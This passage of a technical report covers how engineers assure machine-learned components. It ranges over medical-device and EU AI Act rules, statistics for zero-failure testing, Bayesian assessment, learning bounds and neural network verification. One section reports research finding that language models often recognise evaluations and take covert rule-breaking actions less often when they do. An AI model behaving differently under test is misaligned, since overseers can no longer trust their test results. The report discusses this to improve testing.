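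### Medical devices and planned updates

Medical regulators go further than the others in accepting measured performance as evidence for the learned component itself. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews each device for a stated use. In its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, it recommended that developers describe their training and test data, keep the two separate, and report performance, with a measure of uncertainty, for relevant patient groups.

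An early case was IDx-DR, which the FDA authorised in 2018. The software analyses photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease and decides whether to refer the patient, without a doctor interpreting the image. Its main trial enrolled 900 people at ten primary care sites. The software detected 87.2% of patients with the disease (sensitivity), against a prespecified threshold of 85%, and correctly cleared 90.7% of patients without it (specificity), against a threshold of 82.5%.

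The software's own decisions were thus accepted even though it missed about one case in eight. An emergency braking system with that miss rate would need substantial backup from other components. But the disease usually develops slowly, and a patient who tests negative is due for another screening after a year. Many people with diabetes also get no regular eye examination, so without the software they would often go untested.

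Results like these apply only to the version tested in the trial. Developers may later want to retrain the model, for example because hospitals have bought a new type of camera, but a significant change normally requires another submission to the FDA. A predetermined change control plan lets the developer get approval for certain changes in advance. In 2022, Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve such plans, and the agency issued final guidance for AI-enabled devices in December 2024.

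A plan has three parts. The first describes the intended changes, such as retraining on images from a new camera. The second sets out how the developer will collect data, retrain the model, test it against acceptance criteria and release it. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes. The developer can release the retrained model without another submission only if it meets the criteria. A change the plan doesn't cover, such as using the software to look for a different disease, needs its own review.

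If a plan allows each update's sensitivity to be up to two percentage points below the previous version's, five updates could reduce it from 87% to 77% without breaking the rule. A fixed minimum sensitivity prevents this. The developer also needs fresh test images for each update.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is a law rather than a technical standard, and its strictest duties for products apply to "high-risk" AI systems. These include AI used in areas such as hiring and education, and AI safety components in certain regulated products. The duties largely do not apply directly to cars and aircraft, because the EU regulates them under separate laws that lawmakers are to adapt.

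Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their life. In the instructions for use, providers must state the system's accuracy levels and the metrics they used. They must also make the system resilient to errors and faults, and protect it against attacks such as tampering with training data. The article sets no minimum accuracy. It expressly allows providers to achieve robustness through redundancy, including backup and fail-safe plans, so a provider can rely on the learned component, on guards around it, or on both.

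Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must carry out a conformity assessment before selling it. Providers do this internally for most systems in the areas the Act lists, including hiring, though some biometric systems need assessment by an outside body. For products that already need outside assessment, such as medical devices, the assessor checks the AI requirements as part of the existing procedure. Even a careful internal assessment does not give bystanders the independent check that demonstrated trustworthiness requires.

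The Act treats general-purpose models separately. Providers must document each model, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. A company that builds a hiring tool on a general-purpose model must still make sure the tool meets Article 15. The model provider's documents may help, but they can't show how accurately the tool ranks applicants for a particular job.

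Harmonised standards are supposed to make "appropriate" more specific. Once the EU has listed a standard in its Official Journal, a provider who follows it is legally presumed to conform to the requirements the standard covers. CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, missed the original deadline of April 2025. That October they adopted faster procedures, aiming to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026. The first draft to reach public comment dealt with quality management, and a separate standard is to cover accuracy and robustness.

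The delay contributed to the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed areas and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review. The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025.

### Who decides how low the failure rate must be

Some of these instruments contain numbers, but none sets a general limit on how often a learned component may be wrong.

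| Instrument | Number | What it applies to |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | From below 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour, depending on the level | Safety functions in continuous use, calculated from random hardware failures |
| ISO 26262 | Below 10⁻⁸ per hour at ASIL D | Random hardware failures |
| FDA review | Set for each device | Measured performance for the stated use |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ computing operations in training | Presumption that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk |
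| TR 5469, ISO/PAS 8800, UL 4600, SCSC-153B, DNV's practice | No general pass mark | The developer justifies a limit |

An architect of driver-assistance systems interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* aims for a failure rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour, which is also the hardware target at ASIL D. Engineers can calculate hardware failure rates because manufacturers can measure how often parts wear out and break. A detector's misses are instead systematic failures, which TR 5469 defines as failures that follow deterministically from some cause and that people can remove only by changing the design, the manufacturing or something similar. A frozen network that misses a pedestrian in one image will normally miss her every time it processes that image.

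The older standards rely on rigorous development to address systematic failures in ordinary software, as aviation does. A neural network has a failure rate for a given operational profile, but TR 5469 calls it relatively novel to extend the statistical treatment of hardware failures to the operating environment.

TR 5469 leaves the thresholds to an overall acceptance argument, which has to agree with a general principle of acceptable risk. It names several such principles, which can lead to different conclusions. GAMAB, a French principle, requires a new system to be at least as good overall as the one it replaces. ALARP requires the developer to reduce the risk as far as reasonably practicable. Suppose the brakes in existing cars miss one pedestrian in 1,000, a new system misses one in 2,000, and a cheap second camera would reduce this to one in 10,000. Without the camera, the new system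 satisfies GAMAB but probably not ALARP. An assessor therefore has to examine the developer's choice of principle as well as the measurements.

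## Evidence from testing

Under most of these standards, the developer may propose a limit but must then show that the component meets it. She can do this directly by running the component on many inputs and counting the failures. The number of inputs she needs depends on how low the limit is and on whether the tests resemble real use closely enough to count as evidence.

### How many tests a claim needs

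Suppose a component fails on a randomly chosen demand with probability p. If the tests are independent, it passes n of them in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small. A component that fails at rate p or worse would therefore fail at least one of 3/p tests 95% of the time. If engineers run that many and see no failure, they can claim a rate below p with 95% confidence.

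| Claimed limit on failures per demand | Tests needed, with no failures | Time at one test a minute |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 299 | 5 hours |
| 10⁻³ | 2,995 | 2 days |
| 10⁻⁴ | 29,956 | 3 weeks |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 5,700 years |

Learned components usually fail some tests, and each failure raises the number of tests needed to show that the failure rate is below p. Engineers need about 4.7/p tests with one failure, 6.3/p with two, and 10.5/p with five. A team that wants to show that its detector misses fewer than one pedestrian in a hundred could test it on 300 pedestrians and allow no misses, or on about 1,050 and allow up to five. The team must choose its plan before testing, because if it kept testing until the results looked good, it would sometimes pass a bad detector.

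Testing alone can support useful assurance credit for failure probabilities of 10⁻² or 10⁻³, but not 10⁻⁹. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers a system with a 10⁻⁹ chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years, on average, to produce the first failure, and a single failure gives only a poor estimate of the rate.

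Butler and Finelli find an exception for programs that rarely have to act. If a program has to act only once a month and a test takes a tenth of a second, the average wait falls to 16 days. This doesn't help much with perception, because a detector that processes ten images a second has no idle time for testers to skip. Counting demands rather than images does help, since a car meets far fewer pedestrians than it takes pictures.

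### What a clean record predicts

The 95% in this calculation is how often the test would catch a bad component, not the probability that this particular component is good. To get that probability, an assessor has to state how likely she thought this was before the tests and update that estimate with Bayes' theorem.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, worked out what happens when she starts with no useful beliefs. Let λ be the unknown failure rate per hour, and treat every value of λ as equally plausible. A system with rate λ survives t₀ hours with probability e^(−λt₀), so after t₀ hours without failure the assessor's belief about λ has the density t₀e^(−λt₀). Averaging the chance of surviving another t hours over that belief gives

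P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t = t₀, the probability is one half, so a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has a 50% chance of running for another 1,000 without failure. If the assessor wants a 95% chance, she can look only t₀/19 ahead, or about 53 hours.

This way of representing ignorance is debatable, but Littlewood and Strigini argue that disputing it does not remove the gap of several orders of magnitude between what people can test and what critical systems require. In their example, an assessor who wants a median time to failure of a million hours but can test for only a thousand essentially has to believe in the million-hour figure before testing begins.

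### Starting with some confidence

Most assessors know something about a component before its final tests, but few could defend a complete probability distribution over its failure rate. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only what she can justify, then calculates the least favourable distribution consistent with those statements.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, start from one such statement: the assessor has confidence θ that the failure rate is at or below some engineering goal ε. She wants to end up 95% sure that it is below a looser limit p. In the worst case, a component that meets the goal only just meets it, with a rate of exactly ε. A component that breaks the limit only just breaks it, because then the tests have the hardest time exposing it. After n tests without failure, her confidence is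 at least

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Setting this to 0.95 and solving for n gives

n ≈ ln[0.95(1 − θ) / 0.05θ] / (p − ε)

The table works this out for a goal of 10⁻⁴ and a limit of 10⁻³.

| Confidence in the goal before testing | Tests needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5,710 |
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 90% | 830 |

The ordinary bound requires 2,995 tests, so an assessor at even odds gains nothing from this method, and one who doubts the component has to test more. Zhao and colleagues find the same pattern for fatal accidents in self-driving cars. By the ordinary calculation, claiming that a car is as safe as a human driver takes 275 million miles without a death. It takes 69 million miles with 90% prior confidence that the car is a hundred times safer than a human driver, and 476 million with 10%. No number of tests can justify a limit tighter than ε, because the assessor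 stated no belief about rates below it.

For conventional software, Bloomfield and Rushby estimate how much testing a review of the design and code saves. Once reviewers are 95% sure that a system contains no faults, n hours of operation without failure make another 10n hours without failure likely. An assessor who knew nothing else about the system would have only an even chance of seeing another n hours without failure.

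### Where the confidence could come from

For a learned component, one candidate is the record of the team or the method that produced it. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for this too. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and one knew nothing about it beforehand, the probability that it succeeds again is

(n + 1) / (n + 2)

If eight earlier components all met their goals, the probability that a new one will too is 90%. But showing that each earlier component met a goal of 10⁻⁴, at 95% confidence, takes about 30,000 tests without a failure or an equivalent record in service. The eight also have to resemble the new one, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that engineers have no measure of similarity between software products. Similarity is probably even harder to measure for networks, where a new camera or a different mix of training images can change the result.

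*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) lists other kinds of evidence, such as successful operation elsewhere, the quality of the development process, and detailed analysis of blocks of code. The first two are available for some neural networks. Code analysis covers the program that runs a network but not its weights.

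Zhao and colleagues mostly look outside the learned component for their 90% prior confidence. They suggest it could come from simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify by ordinary means, such as one that stops the car. This is a good argument for confidence in the car, but it doesn't support confidence in the learned component. The best-known example of how prior confidence reduces testing therefore illustrates the dependability perspective.

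The remaining option is expert judgement. An assessor can review earlier tests, robustness results and the developers' records, then use a formal elicitation procedure to express her confidence as a number. The procedure records how she reached the number but does not ensure that it is right. She can at least repeat the calculation with 70% and 50% in place of her figure. If the conclusion no longer holds, it depended on her opinion.

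### When a test fails

A single failure can weaken a conservative argument surprisingly much. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a monitor that either allows a car's planned manoeuvre or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by failing to intervene. In the paper, an assessor has reached 95% confidence after a long run without failures when the monitor fails once.

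If her log records only that the monitor failed, a finite number of further successes will restore her confidence. If it also records that the failure was a missed intervention, her confidence drops to zero and no amount of testing can restore it. This is because her stated beliefs left open the possibility that a good monitor's few failures would all be needless interventions, in which case a missed intervention proves that the monitor is not good.

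The assessor with the more detailed log can avoid this problem by justifying a small minimum rate for each kind of failure. Salako and Muhammad cite some evidence she could use, from a comparison of 16 pedestrian detectors on six sets of images in which every detector kept making errors. They also warn more broadly that the assessor with the poor log regains confidence so easily only because she knows less. Developers who record failures without their type may therefore get a more favourable assessment than the evidence justifies, even from a method designed to be cautious.

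### Tests have to resemble use

All of these calculations need tests drawn at random from the operational profile. If testers can draw them that way, they don't have to think of every hard case, because hard cases will turn up about as often as they do in use. IEC 61508 recommends this kind of testing, though according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* the standard also recognises how hard it is to show extremely low failure rates this way.

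There is no list of all possible images from which to sample perception tests, so teams collect what they can, usually in convenient places and weather. Suppose a detector misses 0.1% of pedestrians by day and 2% at night. If 5% of the test encounters are at night, the measured miss rate is about 0.2%. If 30% of encounters in use are at night, the real rate is about 0.67%, more than three times higher. A team that knows both shares can correct for this by weighting the results, but this method works only for conditions the team thought to record.

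A set of deliberately difficult images has the opposite bias. It is excellent for finding weaknesses, but the failure rate measured on it is a poor estimate of the rate in use.

The tests also have to be independent, which images from a moving car are not. At ten images a second, a team can collect 3,000 in five minutes of driving, with perhaps a dozen people in them. Errors on such images occur in runs, as SMIRK's misses did. The team can remove most of this dependence by counting each pedestrian once, but that also removes most of the sample.

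Some dependence between tests will usually remain, since pedestrians on the same afternoon are seen in the same light. Salako and Muhammad report that small departures from independence can matter a lot. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) found that when prior evidence is weak and tests may be correlated, a conservative assessor's confidence can eventually fall as clean results accumulate. This is because a very long run of successes could come from a good component or from a bad one whose tests were nearly all alike.

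### Somebody has to judge every result

To count failures, testers need to know the right answer for each input. If the person or program judging the outputs misses half of the real failures, testers need 6,000 tests with no observed failures, instead of 3,000, to support a limit of 10⁻³ on the failure rate. They can make this correction only if they know what share of failures the judge misses.

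Judges also report failures that didn't happen. If labellers make one mistake per thousand images, a test with 30,000 images will contain about 30 wrong labels. A perfect detector would seem to fail about 30 times in a test that was supposed to have no failures. Engineers can re-examine each apparent failure by hand, but this corrects only the labelling errors that count against the detector.

Whether a decision was correct sometimes depends on what would have happened otherwise. If a monitor brakes a car and nobody gets hurt, the braking may have been necessary or pointless. Salako and Muhammad describe how analysts use recorded data to simulate what would have happened without the braking, including how other drivers might have reacted. The answer then depends on the simulation, and Salako and Muhammad's own statistical model leaves out this uncertainty.

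Butler and Finelli remark that checking an answer often takes much longer than producing it, which offsets a good part of the time that faster computers save.

### The tested component has to be the one in use

When developers fix a component after a failure, they create a different component. For ordinary software, statisticians have models that predict how reliability grows as developers remove faults. The gains shrink quickly because the frequent faults show up first and the remaining ones take longer and longer to find. Littlewood and Strigini analysed a command and control program whose total testing time, after 40 failures and repairs, was 22 times its estimated mean time to the next failure. After 130, it was 70 times.

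These models generally assume that repairs do no harm. That assumption is less justified when the repair is retraining a network. If the developers retrain on the test images that the old version got wrong, the test set also stops being a fair test of the new version.

Zhao and colleagues calculate how an earlier version's driving record affects the number of miles a new version needs. In their example, version A of a car has driven the 69 million miles required to support its claim. If the assessor is certain that version B is no worse, B needs no further miles. If she is 99% sure, it needs about 19 million, and if she is only 80% sure, it needs about 170 million. B can need more miles than A did because the assessor had strong evidence about A's design but has only the belief that B is probably no worse. They apply the same calculation to a car that moves to another city, where the component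 stays the same but the profile changes.

### Reliability models for learned components

Most tests record only whether one image got the right answer. Xingyu Zhao, Yi Dong and colleagues have developed models that also use the neighbourhood of each image. They divide the possible inputs into small cells, each small enough that every image in it should have the same label. For each cell they estimate how often it comes up in use and what share of it the network gets wrong. The probability of an error on a random input is then

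P(error) = Σ P(input falls in cell i) × (share of cell i that is wrong)

If 90% of inputs fall in cells where the network gets 0.01% wrong and the rest fall in cells where it gets 2% wrong, its overall failure rate is about 0.2%. The error rate within each cell measures robustness, so engineers can use the model to turn robustness results into part of a failure rate. They can't otherwise compare those results with a safety target.

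There are too many cells to examine them all. A grey image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 dimensions, and even dividing each dimension in two gives 2⁷⁸⁴ cells. The researchers therefore sample cells around existing images and estimate the operational profile from a compressed description of the data. They have tried the approach on standard image collections, a simulated underwater vehicle and a real ground vehicle. The assurance case by Dong and colleagues, which Bloomfield and Rushby largely approve of, uses such a model. The case's final number still depends on the estimated profile, the least certain part of the calculation, and on the assumption that labels never change within a cell.

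### Bounds from the theory of learning

One might hope to avoid new tests altogether by proving that a network which does well on its training data must also do well on similar data. Theorists call such a result a generalisation bound. The simplest version says that, with probability 1 − δ,

true error ≤ measured error + √[(ln N + ln(1/δ)) / 2m]

where m is the number of independent examples and N is the number of different networks that training could have produced. The more candidates there are, the more likely it is that one of them fits the examples by luck.

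In an ordinary test on fresh data, the network is chosen before anyone looks at the examples, so N is 1. With 10,000 test images and δ = 5%, the margin is about 1.2 percentage points.

The theorem gives no useful bound on the error rate when it is applied to the training data. SMIRK's detector has about 7.5 million weights. If each can take 256 values, ln N is about 42 million, and with a million training images the margin is 4.6, or 460 percentage points, although an error rate cannot exceed 100%. The developers would need about 200 billion images to reduce the margin to one percentage point.

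Networks do far better in practice than such bounds suggest, and counting candidates can't explain why. In *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization* (2017), Zhang and colleagues trained standard image networks on randomly assigned labels, and the networks learned them almost perfectly. Since the same design can memorise random labels, any useful bound has to take account of what the network learned as well as how much it could have learned. Dziugaite and Roy obtained such a bound in 2017 for a small network that sorted handwritten digits into two groups. It guaranteed an error rate below about 16%, while the rate on test images was about 3%. Later researchers have tightened the method, but using a fresh test set is still a much easier way to get a tight bound on the error rate.

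This matters for aviation because EASA requires numerical bounds. EASA planned to use results from the MLEAP project to help complete its guidance on how to comply. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, applicants typically address the requirement by combining extensive tests on varied and difficult data with theoretical analysis. An applicant could reasonably rely on the tests to support the numerical bound. All of these bounds assume that the new data come from the same distribution as the old data, so none covers a change of country or season.

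### Why coverage says so little

Structural coverage doesn't show whether testers have tried enough different inputs. As Bezzecchi and colleagues pointed out, a single image can give a network full coverage. This is because the computer does the same arithmetic for a unit whether its output is positive or zero.

*DeepXplore* (Pei et al., 2017) proposed a stricter measure called neuron coverage, the share of units whose output exceeds some threshold in at least one test. A picture of an empty road would no longer count as exercising every unit. But units don't have separate jobs that a tester could check one by one, and a unit's activation in one test is no evidence that it will contribute to the right answer in the next.

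*Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada et al., 2020) found that tests generated to raise neuron coverage, the share of neurons that the tests activate, detected fewer defects and looked less natural. Testers could instead try to cover combinations of active and inactive neurons, but a network with 1,000 neurons has up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations, too many to test. It is more useful to measure coverage of the operational design domain, such as the share of weather and lighting conditions that the tests include.

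### A trial that reached its target

The eye-screening software IDx-DR shows what testing can do when the target is achievable. In their 2018 report of its main trial, Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues describe a design that meets the assumptions very well. The patients came from ordinary primary care clinics, where the software was meant to work, and the clinics' own staff took the photographs. The developers finalised the software before the trial. A specialist reading centre judged each patient independently, using wider photographs and three-dimensional scans that the software did not receive.

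The trial analysed 819 of the 900 patients. About 200 of those analysed had the disease, so the 95% confidence interval around the measured sensitivity of 87.2% runs from 81.8% to 91.2%. The best estimate exceeded the 85% threshold, but the interval extends below it, so the true sensitivity could be somewhat lower than the threshold.

To show a miss rate below 10⁻³, the investigators would have needed about 3,000 patients with the disease and no misses. Given the share of trial participants who had the disease, they would have had to recruit more than 12,000 people.

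Other studies show how much the results depend on the grading standard and the clinic. Van der Heijden and colleagues (2018) tested the same product on patients in a Dutch diabetes programme. With identical photographs and software, its sensitivity was 91% when they graded the disease on one standard scale and 68% on another. In 2021, Lee and colleagues compared seven other systems on images from nearly 24,000 American veterans and found sensitivities from 51% to 86%. Beede and colleagues (2020) reported that when Google tried its retinal software in clinics in Thailand, the software rejected 21% of the images as too poor to grade, often because of the lighting in the room. A sensitivity measured only on good photographs excludes patients whose images are rejected.

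### Models that can recognise a test

Testers can replay a recorded street scene to a pedestrian detector and expect the same output as in the car. But a large language model may detect signs that a test request is artificial and respond differently than it would in use.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues tested whether models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Given one of each, the best model would rank the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Both did better on transcripts of a model carrying out tasks with tools than on transcripts of ordinary conversation.

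Models can behave differently when they recognise a test. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research trained models not to take covert actions, such as breaking a rule and hiding it. In one model, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% of test runs. But the researchers also found that models were less likely to act covertly when their reasoning mentioned being tested, and that this awareness partly caused the better behaviour. Some of the improvement may therefore exist only in tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, and that this made testing before release less reliable.

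The zero-failure bound assumes that tests match the operational profile, the mix of requests the model receives in use. This assumption fails if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Suppose a model never fails on tests it recognises but fails once in a hundred requests otherwise. If it recognises all of 3,000 tests, the bound puts its failure rate below 10⁻³, while the real rate in use is 10⁻². More tests of the same kind would only increase confidence in the wrong bound.

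Testers can test for everyday failures by replaying randomly chosen requests from actual use, as long as nothing in the replay shows the model that it is a test. Serious misuse of a tool or password is too rare to sample this way, so testers have to stage opportunities for it. They then need separate evidence that the model can't tell the staged case from a real one, or that it would behave the same way if it could.

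## Evidence from mathematical proof

Even three thousand successful tests leave almost every possible input untried. A proof can cover every input in a stated set X, including an infinite one, by showing that

for every x in X, the output f(x) meets condition P

where f is the trained network. Once developers freeze the weights, f is just a long formula. A program can reason about that formula even if nobody can explain why the weights have their values. Proof is therefore a possible answer to Bloomfield and Rushby's objection that nobody understands learned components well enough, but its value depends on which inputs and which condition engineers can state.

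### A network small enough to check by hand

Many networks are built from units called ReLUs. A ReLU passes on a positive number unchanged and turns a negative number into zero. Take two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, and the network

y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

Suppose y must never exceed 1.5. The network meets this requirement because y is the gap between the two inputs and can't be more than 1. A verifier, a program that checks such requirements, has to prove this from the formula.

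The simplest method, interval propagation, computes the range of each unit in turn. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so the first ReLU outputs a number between 0 and 1. The second ReLU's output has the same range, so their sum lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the requirement, because it allows both units to output 1 at once, which would require x₁ to be both larger and smaller than x₂.

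Splitting the problem into two cases solves this. If x₁ is at least x₂, the second ReLU outputs 0 and y = x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1. If x₁ is smaller, the first ReLU outputs 0 and y = x₂ − x₁, which is also at most 1. Every input falls into one of these cases, so y never exceeds 1.5.

Modern verifiers also use better bounds, which record how each unit depends on the inputs. For z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) never rises above the straight line (z + 1)/2. Using this line for both ReLUs gives

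y ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2 = 1

The inputs cancel out, and the verifier doesn't have to split anything. Applying such lines layer by layer is called linear bound propagation. But at z = 0 the line is 0.5 above the true value, and in a deep network these gaps can add up until the final bound is useless.

### Searching through the cases

A branch-and-bound verifier first computes bounds for the whole input set and stops if they prove the condition. Otherwise it picks a ReLU whose input could be positive or negative, splits the problem into those two cases and computes tighter bounds for each. It keeps splitting the unsettled cases until it has proved the condition for all of them, found a counterexample (an input that breaks the condition) or run out of time. Some verifiers split the range of an input instead, which works well if the network has only a few inputs.

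Solver-based methods search directly for a counterexample. In the small network, a solver would look for x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1 that make y greater than 1.5, and the requirement holds if there are none. Standard solvers for linear inequalities can't handle ReLUs, so *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) extended one to handle them. The program stores each ReLU's input and output as separate numbers, which at first don't have to fit the ReLU function. It then corrects the mismatches one by one, and splits a ReLU into two cases only after correcting it five times. Splitting about a tenth of the ReLUs was often enough to settle the rest.

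This saves a lot of work, since a network with 300 ReLUs has 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) combinations of cases. But Katz and colleagues also showed that verifying even simple properties is NP-complete, so probably no method will be fast on every network.

### Proofs about aircraft collision avoidance

The early test case was ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to avoid other aircraft. Its developers had stored the advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, which they worried was too large for certified aircraft computers. As an experiment, they replaced the table with 45 neural networks that needed less than three megabytes in total.

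Each network has 300 ReLUs and about 13,000 weights. Its five inputs are the distance and direction of the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five pieces of advice ("clear of conflict", a weak or strong left turn, and a weak or strong right turn), and the system gives the one with the lowest score. Engineers had already tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but those tests could not rule out a bad answer in a situation they did not cover.

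Katz and colleagues checked ten properties. The table gives six of them.

| Property | Networks checked | Result in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer in time for 4 |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, counterexamples for 35 |
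| If the intruder is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all |
| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | 1 | Proved |
| If the vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | No answer in time |
| If the vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", the new advice is "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | Counterexample |

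The 41 proofs for the first property took about 110 hours. The last counterexample confirmed a disagreement between the network and the original table that engineers had seen in simulations, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

The 35 counterexamples to the second property turned out to be harmless. The networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice, so they may score "clear of conflict" badly even when the intruder is far away, and people later judged this acceptable. The property was too strict. A property that is too weak is more dangerous, because a network can provably satisfy it and still be unsafe.

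ACAS Xu is unusually well suited to proof. Its inputs are physical quantities, so one property can cover every intruder within a region of the sky, including positions that nobody tested. Such a result could be substantial evidence for a network in an assurance case. But ten properties don't describe everything a collision-avoidance system should do, and each concerns a single piece of advice, while a collision depends on a sequence of them.

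Engineers can also let a program suggest which properties to prove. Brat's *Are we ready for the first EASA guidance* describes Prophecy, a NASA tool that infers a likely rule from a trained network and then tries to prove it. For example, the rule might be that all inputs in a certain region lead to the same output. This helps a reviewer find out what the network does, but she still has to decide whether it should behave that way.

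### What verifiers can settle in 2026

Researchers compare their verifiers in a yearly competition. Each question consists of a network, a set of inputs, a condition and a time limit. Eight teams took part in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner et al., *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*), and eleven teams entered a total of thirteen tools in 2026 (Ladner, Kaulen et al., *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bound propagation with branch and bound.

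In the main track, α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of 3,373 questions, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Nearly a third of the questions concerned tiny networks of about 4,000 weights that classify sentences, and it settled all of those. It settled 91% of the rest. The table shows its results on seven other sets of questions.

| Networks | Weights in each | Proofs | Counterexamples | Unsettled |
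|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Estimating the remaining life of an aircraft part | 60,000 to 262,000 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs, with weights of mostly +1 or −1 | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Small photographs in 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Small photographs in 200 classes | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
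| VGG-16, a large image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

In 2017, proving the first ACAS Xu property took almost three hours on average, but three tools have since settled each of the benchmark's 186 questions within 116 seconds.

The number of weights is a poor guide to difficulty. Some of the 18 questions about VGG-16, by far the largest network in the table, let only one pixel change. The vision transformers are much smaller, but they contain operations that are harder to bound than a ReLU. Their designers also made them shallow and narrow so that verifiers might be able to verify them. The questions for the transformers and the small photographs exclude images that a basic method could already verify, so these rates do not show how often a proof would succeed on a randomly chosen image.

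The competition also included a version of the object detector YOLO. α,β-CROWN proved in 66 of 72 cases that at least one box would still find the same object after small changes to the image. But the detector took images of only 52 by 52 pixels, far smaller than a car's detector would have to handle, and its designers had replaced its main part with a much smaller network.

### Verifiers make mistakes too

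A verifier is unsound if it can report a proof of something false. The organisers penalised answers from eight of the thirteen tools, ranging from one answer for α,β-CROWN to 955 for Agate. These numbers are not a count of false proofs, because they also include missing or invalid counterexamples. Agate's developer says that a late bug spoiled the counterexamples the tool reported.

The competition could also miss false proofs. The organisers usually don't know the right answer, so they detect a false proof only when another tool finds a valid counterexample. On the vision transformers, the tool ACT reported 200 proofs out of 200, compared with 123 for the overall winner. The questions left out most images with known counterexamples, and their designers warn that the set may not reveal unsound tools. These results therefore don't show whether ACT's additional proofs are genuine.

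Another tool, SobolBox, samples inputs and searches around the most promising ones for a violation. If it finds none, it reports that the condition holds, without attempting a proof. Its developer describes these reports as "high-confidence but unsound". The competition counted 204 of them alongside other tools' proofs, and SobolBox received only two penalties in total. A tool can therefore do well in the competition with evidence from testing.

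An engineer who relies on a verifier therefore also needs evidence that the verifier works correctly. One remedy is to have the verifier write out its proof in a form that a much simpler program can check. Ladner and colleagues name this as a long-term goal for the competition.

### How accurate a provably stable network can be

For images, researchers mostly prove local robustness, which means that no small change to the pixels of a given test image changes the network's label. Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which the network's label is correct and a verifier proves local robustness.

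Ladner and colleagues give figures for networks trained to make such proofs easier. One network, which sorts small photographs into ten classes, was right on 83.5% of unchanged images. Its certified accuracy was 66.0% when each colour value could change by up to 2 levels out of 255. For a similar network trained to withstand changes of up to 8 levels, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%. Ordinary networks get over 95% of these photographs right, so developers give up a lot of accuracy to obtain the proofs.

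Randomised smoothing scales to much larger networks because it doesn't use their weights. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) describes the standard version, which adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs the network on each copy and chooses the most common label. If someone alters the image slightly, its noisy copies will look much like those of the original, so the share of copies given each label can't change much.

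This idea leads to an exact rule. Suppose the winning label would get at least a share p of the votes if one could try every possible noisy copy. Then it also wins for every image within a distance

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the colour values, on a scale from 0 to 1.

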